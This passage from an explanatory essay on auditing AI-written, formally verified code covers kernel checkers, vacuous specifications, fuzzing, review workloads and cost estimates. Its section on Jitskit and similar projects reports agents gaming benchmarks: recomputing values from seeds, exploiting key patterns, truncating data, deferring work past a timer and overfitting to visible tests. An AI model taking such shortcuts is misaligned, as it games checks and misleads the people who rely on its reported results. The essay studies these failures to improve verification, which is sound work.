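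Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson, who developed Isabelle, questioned whether independent checkers help at all. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Such cases soon appeared. OpenAI used a model specialised in security to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents another bug, present in several official releases. Checkers that build the relevant rule themselves rejected the false proof. However, these examples all came from people deliberately looking for kernel bugs, so they don't show how often a second checker catches an error in an ordinary project.

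A more thorough remedy is to verify the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. A translation into Rust, con-ron, guards against bugs in Lean's own compiler. The command `lake check --paranoid` now runs a project through the official kernel and four others. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but the method of exporting proofs to outside checkers doesn't yet scale to projects of tens of millions of lines.

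Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent exploit a kernel bug without being told to. For a typical software proof, such an exploit is probably the least likely of the failures the audit covers, but checking for it takes only one command on a project of ordinary size.

*The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, applies Buzzard's four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved, and readers had to compare the text with the code to find them.

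### Testing the assumptions and the specification

A theorem with impossible assumptions is true but useless. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark for translating mathematics into Lean. The source contained the deliberate error that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translating model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean can prove the false conclusion.

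Mei and Douglas detect this mechanically with a tool that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The test can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use. Proving that at least one case meets all the assumptions is safer, and for `largest_correct` that case can be the list containing only 3.

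One case proves little about the others, though. The early xv6 theorem that assumed a fresh disk at every restart would have passed this check, because a machine that never restarts meets the assumption. An auditor should pick cases that matter in use, such as a restart after saving a file.

Sometimes the assumptions are too complicated for this. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a proof that assumed published theorems. The proof's developers gave GPT-6 Astra several hours to prove something they thought out of reach, or to refute one of the published results. It didn't prove the target, but it found wrong claims in two of the published sources. The developers then proved results from the sources in Lean, one source at a time, instead of assuming them.

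The specification should also be tested with results that it should reject. In the `IsMax` example, the auditor can use Lean to prove that 0 counts as a maximum of −4 and −2, which exposes the missing requirement. With Dafny, the auditor can also put a bug into the code, such as starting the running maximum at 0, and run the verifier again. If Dafny still accepts the program, the specification allows the bug. This test is less informative in Lean or Rocq, where changing the program can break a hand-written proof even if the theorem is still true.

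*Algebraic World Model* (2026) proves statements about games from a formal model of their rules. It tested its checks with deliberate errors. Lean rejected all 12 invalid proofs, and a separate audit flagged all six vacuous theorems, which Lean would have accepted. None of the checks detected wrong rules in the model or a theorem about the wrong goal.

### Three meanings of "verified"

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often a verified program has a specification worth proving. They distinguish three "failure surfaces":

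- *Acceptance (Surface A).* Does the verifier accept the program?
- *Binding (Surface B).* Does at least one postcondition refer to a definition in a separate specification file?
- *Fidelity (Surface C).* Does the specification capture what the user wanted?

They illustrate the difference with the array maximum. In one example, the specification file defines the maximum correctly, but the method has no `ensures` line, so Dafny never compares the code with the definition. In another, the method refers to the definition, but the definition is too weak. It might look like this:

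```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

For 5, 3 and 7 this returns 0, and Dafny accepts it.

A script can check binding in under 10 milliseconds per component, but it rejects a good postcondition such as `ensures r == 2 * x`, which refers to no separate definition, and wrongly accepts a definition that is always true.

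For the first experiment, the researchers rebuilt an earlier pipeline that writes Dafny programs and translates them into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, ten times per problem.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
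| Accepted programs that passed the binding check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Attempts that passed the tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

Acceptance was 36 to 52 times as common as binding. But the binding check rejects some good specifications, so the more serious result is that about nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked, for example, that they terminate and don't read outside an array, but not that they return the right answer. The cause was probably the example in the pipeline's prompt, which had no postcondition and instead listed expected results in `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of summarising the pipeline with a single verification rate, not the pipeline itself, which worked as its designers intended.

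The second experiment used the researchers' own pipeline, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the binding check. The pipeline wrote Rust programs through Dafny, again with Opus 4.7.

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

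Some of these failures may have causes other than a wrong specification. A program can run out of time, as AxDafny's verified solutions often did, or the translation to Rust can introduce an error.

The other check in this experiment tests the specification directly. It turns the postcondition into a program that must accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, and compares the precondition with a reference. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed this check. About a third of the 1,545 verified programs therefore had both working code and an adequate specification. The hidden tests did not reveal the weak specifications because the model had written correct code anyway.

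These results come from one model, and a different prompt might have produced many more postconditions in the first experiment. The paper recommends that anyone who publishes a verification rate also report binding or fidelity, and preferably both. This recommendation doesn't depend on the exact rates.

### Comparing the model with the running program

Tolmach and Klaus describe how researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model from the paper that introduced etcd's algorithm. It passed every check but matched little of etcd's actual code. On the benchmark, formal models written by leading language models scored almost 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

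Tolmach and Klaus recommend a mechanical translator with fixed rules, because a bug in one rule needs only one repair. Differential fuzzing takes less effort. It runs the model and the program on the same random inputs and compares the results. The CPython and xv6 projects used similar comparisons, and the xv6 comparison showed that the disk model left out real behaviour. Random inputs can miss rare differences, so extreme values are worth adding by hand. An auditor can skip comparing the model with the program only if the proof is about the exact file that runs, and must still test the model of the processor.

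### What fuzzing found in a verified library

Lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem would also hold if compression and decompression only copied the data, but other proofs cover parts of the compression format.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when the site's author had a Claude agent attack the library in April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation first, so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, 105 million runs in all. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover, one in an unverified part of the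 library and one in Lean itself.

The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. This code read the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and requested that much memory without checking whether the size was plausible. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. It computed this sum in 64 bits, where a sum that reaches 2⁶⁴ starts again from 0, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it reserved only 23 bytes. It then allowed a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and no proof about lean-zip could have caught it, because those proofs assume that the runtime works.

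The unverified archive code passed the attacker's number to the runtime without checking it, so one check on the size would have blocked this route to both bugs. Fuzzing is most useful where unverified code passes outside data to verified code or to the runtime.

Users can easily lose track of which code has been proved. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reported vulnerabilities in three partly verified cryptographic libraries. The makers replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Even if they are right, attackers can exploit bugs in the unverified parts. A seller who calls a library verified should therefore state which files and functions the proofs cover.

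### What a checked proof can replace

In the interview with Lorica, De Moura argues that specifications and machine-checked proofs can replace trust in code. Buyers of software currently have to trust its authors and their reviews and tests, but with a proof they can rerun the checker themselves.

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services. They agree that AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but argue that the difficult part is now the specification and the model. For example, before anyone can prove anything about a queue that several parts of a program use at once, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the program may run out of memory, and which operations other parts can interrupt. A checker can't make these decisions, and a proof is still valid when the model leaves one of them out.

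Both sides have a professional or commercial stake, since de Moura leads Lean's development and Runtime Verification sells the expertise it describes as scarce. They disagree less than it first appears, because the interview also covers gaps in requirements and models. Whether machines can close those gaps remains an open question.

So far the evidence favours Runtime Verification's position. People found kernel bugs mainly by hunting for them, whereas weak or mismatched statements turned up in ordinary use, in OpenAI's papers and in the verified programs that Vempaty and colleagues tested. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Of its translations, 89.5 per cent compiled but only 60.5 per cent were faithful. Lean-zip supports de Moura on a narrower point, since a determined attack found no bugs in the code the proofs covered.

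In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that no algorithm can translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully. An auditor can still settle a particular specification by asking what the client meant. Their more relevant finding for auditors is that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the written proof. Similarly, an agent's English explanation of why a program works may be wrong even when the Lean proof establishes its own theorem.

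### When the statement is easier to read than the program

An audit takes much less work than reading the code when the program is complicated but its purpose is simple. For example, the contract of the triconnectivity test from the Dafny project is much simpler than its algorithm. Similarly, the specification of a very fast program can be a short, slow program whose answers the fast one must match, so the auditor reads only the slow one.

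A complete specification is no easier to check than the code when the program is mostly a list of decisions. Suppose a parcel service charges £5 up to 2 kg, £8 up to 5 kg and £12 above that, with extra charges for islands. The specification has to repeat every price and limit, so it is about as long as the code, and a wrong price is just as easy to miss in either. It makes more sense to prove a few short properties, such as that every weight has a price and that a heavier parcel never costs less to the same address. Someone who knows the business can then compare the prices in the code with the official list.

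Operating systems fall in between. The theorem about xv6's screen output depends on the processor model and another 4,627 lines of definitions, not far short of the 6,600 lines in the kernel itself. But the proof covers every order in which several processor cores might run the kernel's code, which a person could not work out by reading it.

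## Reviewing generated code that carries no proof

Most generated code never gets a formal specification, let alone a proof. A developer or an agent submits a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase), automatic tests run on it, another developer may read it, and someone merges it. Whether a proof is worth the effort depends partly on how much of people's time this review takes and which faults it stops.

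### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so conditions for AI use were unusually favourable.

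| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled, but how much of that came from AI is less certain. Developers started using the tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same month. They estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output by about 46 per cent. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether AI caused it.

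Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, and their number grew about ninefold.

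Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for size. They received slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. He et al. conclude that the delay came from a backlog of reviews rather than from extra rework.

Human review hasn't declined equally everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organisations with notable AI projects. Reviewers there still looked at about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, as they had in early 2024, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 points lower. But by June 2026, the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46 per cent for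 the others. Some of the others probably contain AI-written code too, because the method detects only AI use that leaves a trace.

### What a revert rate can show

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. At the company that doubled its output, reverts stayed stable or fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If many more changes had visibly broken the product, that share would have risen, so He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

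The revert rate is much weaker evidence about the number of defects. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. The team notices 20 of the faults, reverts 10 changes and repairs the other 10, so the revert rate is 1 per cent. Now suppose 100 of the next 1,000 changes are faulty, but the team reads less of its code and again notices only 20 and reverts 10. The revert rate is still 1 per cent, although 80 faults have gone unnoticed instead of 30.

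Rapid growth also temporarily lowers the revert rate, because many of this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes. And if AI makes repairs easier, a team has less reason to revert. Bug fixes per developer grew faster at this company than pull requests overall, 2.6 times against 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, but this comparison is coarse because it doesn't show whether the fix touched the same files.

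Companies cite revert counts as evidence of reliability, though these counts miss faults that nobody has found yet. Storm and Shamim (2026), in *Five months treating bugs like patients*, report that a team of agents at the database company Cockroach Labs handled more than a million lines of code in five months with only seven reverts. They take this as proof that such a process can build complex software safely. The low count does suggest that few changes failed badly and immediately. But a count per million lines isn't a revert rate, because each revert undoes a whole change, which can span many lines.

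### Much more code, a little more software

If people have to read, approve and release what AI writes, faster writing should produce a smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocompletion, interactive agents and autonomous agents, the combined effects were:

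| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this output:

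Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code, X, while H stays at 1 raises Y by 21 per cent. An unlimited amount of code would raise Y by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an illustration, not the paper's estimate, but Y has a ceiling for any weights as long as the elasticity is below 1.

The results are consistent with a human bottleneck, but they don't show that code review is the main one. People also have to decide what to build, combine the changes and choose when to publish. Counting releases misses any growth in what each release contains. The data come largely from public code and leave out most software that companies write for themselves. The company that He and colleagues studied did merge twice as many pull requests per developer, partly by accepting many of them without human review. Skipping review can ease the bottleneck, but the firm then needs some other reason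 to trust the code.

These gains are recent. In a randomised trial in early 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19 per cent longer with AI. This slowdown is a poor guide to current tools, because the trial used tools that are now several generations old and took place in mature projects. In such projects, He and colleagues also found the smallest gains, about 12 per cent in repositories from before 2022 (not statistically significant) compared with 44 per cent in newer ones. The trial still shows that people can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them, since the developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

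### How much reviewers catch

The figures so far do not measure how many faults reviewers find. In the TiCoder user study described earlier, people who only read five short candidate programs judged them correctly 40 per cent of the time, which gives some idea of how hard the task is. Each of those programs was a single function whose purpose could be stated in one sentence. Someone reviewing a 61-line change to a system of several million lines also has to know what the surrounding code requires.

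Reviewers are less likely to read code carefully when there is more of it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, describes fatigue that leads to shallow or skipped reviews. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers reported more pull requests and said that low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers added to the pressure on them.

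Some developers have concluded that human review isn't worth keeping. The software company StrongDM forbids it in the instructions it gives its agents. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* reports better quality from heavy testing without review than from any process that relied on review. That is one person's experience, and it began at an employer with unusually thorough testing, including routine fuzzing. Relying on tests alone can mean using anything from a handful of examples to millions of generated inputs.

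The more common response is to add automated reviewers. The developers in the *Level Up!* interviews said that AI review improved both quality and speed. They used it to draft comments, understand changes and decide which ones deserved attention. METR's trial is a reason to treat such reports with some caution. At the company with the doubled target, automated review covered 84 per cent of pull requests, but each human reviewer still handled twice as many as before. The load might have been heavier without automated review, but we can't tell from the study because everyone got it at about the same time.

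Several automated reviewers are also less independent than they look. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviewers who work from the same incomplete requirements can all miss the same omission. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30 of 100 faults. If they miss faults independently, only about 3 escape all of them. But suppose 20 of the 30 are invisible to every reviewer because the requirements don't cover them. Each reviewer then misses only 10 of the other 80 faults, and the three together miss almost none of those, but all three miss the 20, as would a fourth reviewer with the same documents.

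### A database that recomputed its contents

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) give the best-known example of such an omission. They built Jitskit, a system of agents that writes a key-value store, which is a database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The agents rewrote the store repeatedly to make it faster on YCSB, a standard benchmark. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed suddenly rose about sixfold, and the new version passed every correctness test.

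A human reviewer found the gain surprising, read the code and discovered a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. It worked like this:

1. YCSB doesn't use real data. It calculates each value from the key and a small starting number, the seed.
2. When the benchmark saved a value, the agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed.
3. When the benchmark asked for the value, the store repeated the calculation and returned exactly the right bytes.

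In Liu and colleagues' example workload, 250 million values of 100 bytes take up 25 gigabytes, about three times the 8-gigabyte memory limit. The seeds need only 4 gigabytes, so they fit in memory and the store hardly uses the much slower disk. The store would be useless for a user's own data, because nobody can reconstruct an arbitrary 100-byte value from a 16-byte seed.

Citing a talk by one of the researchers, Lorica (2026) writes in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that the agent had stopped storing data. This simplifies the original account, in which the store still kept something for every key, but too little to recover an arbitrary value.

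Human review caught this trick, but the size of the gain gave the reviewer a strong clue. A gain of 10 per cent might not have made anyone look. The researchers responded by changing the tests so that values contain randomness the store can't predict, and by checking that data survive restarts and memory shortages.

The agent took another shortcut in the index, which records where the store keeps each value. A normal index scrambles the keys to spread them out. The agent found that the keys in one set of test data were consecutive whole numbers and used their last binary digits directly as positions. With eight positions, keys 0 to 7 each get their own, but key 11 gets the same position as key 3. The code could not handle such collisions, so with other keys it would have silently returned wrong data.

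Jitskit now includes an automated auditor, which reads the code every few rounds, looks for shortcuts of this kind and writes new tests against them. Each discovery becomes a permanent check, unlike another model's opinion. The same language model without Jitskit's planner, critic and auditor cheated on several workloads. It truncated values to fit a fixed space in one and postponed some of the work until after the benchmark's timer had stopped in another. This comparison removes several components at once, so it doesn't show how much the auditor contributes. People had also identified some of the shortcuts before they built the auditor.

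In a similar project, described in *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), an agent designed a protocol that lets several computers agree on a shared record. It made the protocol look faster by sending every request over two connections and using whichever copy arrived first. The researchers removed this trick by hand before the final evaluation. They had already added a hidden set of tests and told the agent that it existed. Hidden tests expose a program that fits only the visible ones, but they don't help when both sets have the same unrealistic conditions.

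Most failures of this kind involve no trick. *SpecBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents build whole systems but can see only some of the tests. One system passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature. An SQL database built this way handled each feature on its own but failed when a query combined them. Even tests written by experts miss some faults. Krentsel and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, in which 7.8 per cent of the solutions that had counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

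### What a proof would have caught

Requiring a proof would have exposed the recomputed values if the specification said that every read must return the last value saved, for all possible values. The verifier would have rejected the program because it violates that requirement for nearly all values. If the specification had covered only the benchmark's values, the program would have passed verification. A store that loses all its data in a power cut would also have passed, unless the specification covered restarts.

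Krentsel and colleagues sort such failures into three gaps. The *evaluation gap* is the difference between meeting the stated requirements and passing the check, and a sound proof closes it completely. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions the check assumes and those in real use. A proof closes neither of the last two, so the audit described in the previous section concentrates on them.

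Agents wrote the database engine GenDB-V with formal verification, and its developers report that it is 22 to 61 times as fast as two established engines, Umbra and DuckDB. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), a blog post by database specialists, explains why a gain of that size can't come from ordinary query processing. On one computer, Umbra takes about 540 milliseconds to run the benchmark's 22 queries, and moving the data from memory to the processor takes about 280 milliseconds. An engine that reads the same data could therefore be at most about twice as fast as Umbra.

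GenDB-V gets most of its advantage by preparing special data structures for the benchmark's queries. A second mode without them is about three times as fast as its competitors, but there the agents used their knowledge of how the benchmark generates its data. The generator uses only eight of every 32 possible order numbers, in a fixed pattern, so the engine can calculate where an order is stored instead of searching for it. The code checks whether the data follow the pattern, so this need not lead to wrong answers. But the reported speed applies only to data that follow it, and a proof that the answers are correct doesn't cover speed.

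### Three ways to accept the same code

The table applies each method to faults described so far. The first row covers the program from the opening section that returns 0 for the largest of −4 and −2.

| | Tests alone | Tests and human review | Proof with an audited specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running maximum that starts at 0 | Accepted unless a test uses only negative numbers | Accepted unless a test or the reviewer considers negative numbers | Rejected |
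| Database that recomputes values | Accepted | Caught, because the gain looked suspicious | Rejected if the specification covers all values |
| Database engine tuned to its benchmark | Accepted | Caught by outside specialists | Accepted, because the proof doesn't cover speed |
| Fault in a library or runtime outside the change | Caught only if a test triggers it | Hard to see, because the code isn't part of the change | Accepted if the proof assumes that this code works |
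| Human work on the first version | Writing tests | Writing tests and reading the code | Settling and auditing the specification, and directing the proof if agents get stuck |
| Human work on each later change | Adding tests | Adding tests and reading the change | Auditing any statement that changed, and sometimes helping to repair the proof |

Relying on tests alone takes the least human time, but letting an agent retry until the tests pass increases the number of wrong programs that users receive. Unlike tests or proofs, human review might catch a problem that nobody anticipated, whether in the code, the requirements or the test conditions. It is also the least predictable of the three, since the result depends on who reads the change, how tired they are and whether something looks odd to them. A proof is dependable, but only for what its specification covers.

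The bottom row matters most when agents produce many changes. Human review takes more work as the amount of code grows, and reviewers at the company with the doubled target responded by commenting on a smaller share of it. With a proof, a person has to review the specification again only when it changes. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly optimised lean-zip, the verified compression library. Lean rechecked the proof after each change, so nobody had to inspect every new version in detail. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust version took 5.77 seconds, though other libraries were faster than both and lean-zip used more memory.

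That arrangement suits compression because the main requirement, recovering the original data, stays the same however often the code changes. When a product's features change every week, much of its specification changes too, and people have to audit the specification again each time.

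## Comparing costs and choosing how much a person does

An hour of expert attention is worth far more on a payment system than on a script that renames photographs, even if an agent makes the same mistakes in both. A rough cost estimate helps decide where to spend those hours.

### The break-even rule

The total expected cost of a project is

C = wH + M + F + pD

- H is the number of hours people spend on it, and w is the cost of an hour.
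- M is the cost of computing.
- F is the expected cost of later changes, including repairs to proofs.
- p is the chance that the finished program contains an undetected error, and D is the damage that the error would do.

Suppose a person spends h extra hours, which lowers the chance of an undetected error from p to q. The cost of labour rises by wh and the expected damage falls by (p − q)D. If M and F don't change, the extra hours pay when

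wh < (p − q)D

The table works this out for 40 extra hours at $100 each, which cost $4,000. All the figures are assumptions.

| Damage from an error | Risk removed | Expected damage prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 2 percentage points | $10,000 | Gain of $6,000 |
| $100,000 | 2 percentage points | $2,000 | Loss of $2,000 |
| $500,000 | 0.5 percentage points | $2,500 | Loss of $1,500 |

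Nobody knows p exactly, so it is often easier to calculate how much the hours would have to reduce it. With damage of $500,000, the 40 hours break even if they lower p by 4,000/500,000, or 0.8 percentage points. People can often judge whether the work would prevent a failure in at least one of 125 similar projects, even when they can't estimate p.

The rule applies to each block of hours separately. If the first 10 hours remove 1.5 points of risk and the next 30 remove 0.5, the first block costs $1,000 and saves $7,500, while the second costs $3,000 and saves $2,500. The 40 hours together save more than they cost, but the person should stop after 10.

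Savings on later changes count too. In the second row of the table, the 40 hours of work cost $2,000 more than they save. If that work also produces a cleaner design that saves 10 hours on each of three later changes, it saves another $3,000, for a net gain of $1,000.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of the same decision, includes the cost of redoing the work when a check finds an error. It also treats the worker's interests separately from the institution's, which matters because a developer who spends hours checking but doesn't bear the damage from errors has reason to check too little. Open-source software has the same problem on a larger scale. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that verifying a library such as OpenSSL would benefit all its users, but the cost would fall mainly on its maintainers. D should therefore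 include the users' losses, and the users may have to help pay for the hours of verification.

A team may also have more worthwhile checks than people to do them. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), companies often budget for AI licences before checking the results is budgeted for. When time is short, it makes sense to rank the checks by how much damage they prevent per hour of work. The 40 hours in the first row prevent $250 of damage per hour, so a check that prevents $400 per hour should come first.

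### Which hours reduce the risk

Of the five jobs, specifying and accepting lower p the most, because they can catch errors that a proof checker can't. Time spent on the proof hardly affects p, but it can save money. For example, if an agent is likely to spend another $3,000 on a failing approach, five hours of an expert's time on a hint would cost $500 and could avoid that expense. Planning mainly reduces the costs of computing and later changes, and on a large system it can determine whether the proof gets finished.

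*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project in which Hickey directed five agents that built a small verified compiler and a processor design. He spent his own time on theorem statements, designs and decisions, and read none of the proofs. An agent that used up its budget had to stop and report failure, and an agent working on a proof was not allowed to weaken the theorem statement.

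### Three projects

The next table applies the rule to three projects, again with assumed figures and a wage of $100 an hour. The hours cover only the jobs that the person keeps.

| | Small function | File parser | Concurrent storage system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs the person keeps | Specify, accept | Specify, accept | Specify, plan, accept |
| Hours | 2 | 30 | 400 |
| Cost of the hours | $200 | $3,000 | $40,000 |
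| Damage from an error | $5,000 | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Risk removed | 5 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Expected damage prevented | $250 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Break-even risk reduction | 4 points | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |

`Largest` is a small function with a clear specification, so the person only judges a few examples, reads the two postconditions and checks that the proved theorem still contains them. An agent can do the rest. Spending another eight hours reading the code and proof would cost $800 and, if the remaining risk is one percentage point, prevent at most $50 of damage. If the same function goes into an insulin pump and an error could cost $5 million, ten hours spent on a second, independent specification would cover their $1,000 cost by removing only 0.02 percentage points of risk.

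The person should get more involved if two independently written specifications disagree on some input, or if the agent asks to change a statement. Repeated failure on such a small proof is also a warning, because the claim may be false.

For **a file parser that must never crash**, the property is standard and valuable to prove. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs. Brun and colleagues list not crashing on valid inputs among the requirements that people assume without writing them down. A parser that opens files from strangers needs a stronger guarantee that it won't crash on any input.

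The person still has to choose which functions the theorem covers and how large the files may be. Before accepting the result, they also have to read every change the agent made to the parser, because the agent could prevent crashes by making the parser reject all files. The agent can do the planning, coding and proving.

Whether to also prove that the parser extracts the right data is a separate decision. Suppose that writing a specification of the file format takes 200 hours, or $20,000, and that the proof lowers the chance of a $500,000 loss by one percentage point. This reduces the expected loss by only $5,000, so ordinary tests are the better choice. If a formal version of the format already exists and adapting it takes 30 hours, the cost falls to $3,000 and the proof is worth doing.

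Signs of trouble include a patched parser that rejects files the old one accepted, a test program that returns early on awkward inputs, and plans to use the parser in a multithreaded program.

For a concurrent storage system, the person should also do the planning, because current agents are weakest at organising a large proof. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the proofs from concurrent Rust code and asked agents to restore them without changing the code or its specification. Four agent programs running GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 75 to 85 per cent of the 75 gaps when given one gap at a time. When all the selected gaps in a module were open at once, they completed only 29 to 47 per cent of the 17 modules.

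Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one. This may be true, but their results don't prove it. A module combined about four gaps on average, and an agent with an 80 per cent chance of closing each gap would close all four 41 per cent of the time if the gaps were independent. The agents also had the same 20 minutes for a whole module as for a single gap. Either explanation is a reason to plan projects so that agents get small pieces and more time.

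*Vero* (2026) gives similar evidence for whole projects. The strongest agent tested wrote the code and all the proofs for 27 of 43 multi-module Lean projects. *Vero* attributes the failures to poor organisation across the project rather than weakness at individual proofs. The benchmark contains almost no concurrent protocols, so a storage system would probably be harder.

Dividing the system well may also reduce the work of proving it correct. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper about an operating system built on seL4, cites a finding that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If that held exactly, dividing a system into ten independent modules, each with a tenth of the specification, would cut the total effort to a tenth (10 × (1/10)² = 1/10). Real modules save less because someone must also specify how they interact, and the seL4 team reported that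 these interfaces were rarely small or stable.

The square law is also an unreliable basis for a budget. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines it with seL4's 20 person-years and estimates that 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years even if AI made the work ten times faster. As the article acknowledges, the estimate is based on one project and leaves out the effort of writing specifications. No one knows whether proofs written by agents follow the same law.

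For the storage system, the person decides what must survive a power cut, which lock protects which data, and what each module must guarantee to the others. Agents write the code and the proofs of individual modules. The person should step in when a change to one module keeps breaking proofs in others, when a proof grows for days without closing any goals, or when an agent adds an assumption about the disk.

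If an error would cost only $1 million, the 400 hours would cost $40,000 and prevent $20,000 of damage. The team could instead verify only the recovery code and test the rest. If that takes 100 hours and removes 1.5 of the two percentage points, it costs $10,000 and prevents $15,000 of damage.

### Why a small change can break a proof

The later changes in F can cost more than the first version. Take a Lean function that returns the last digit of a number:

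```
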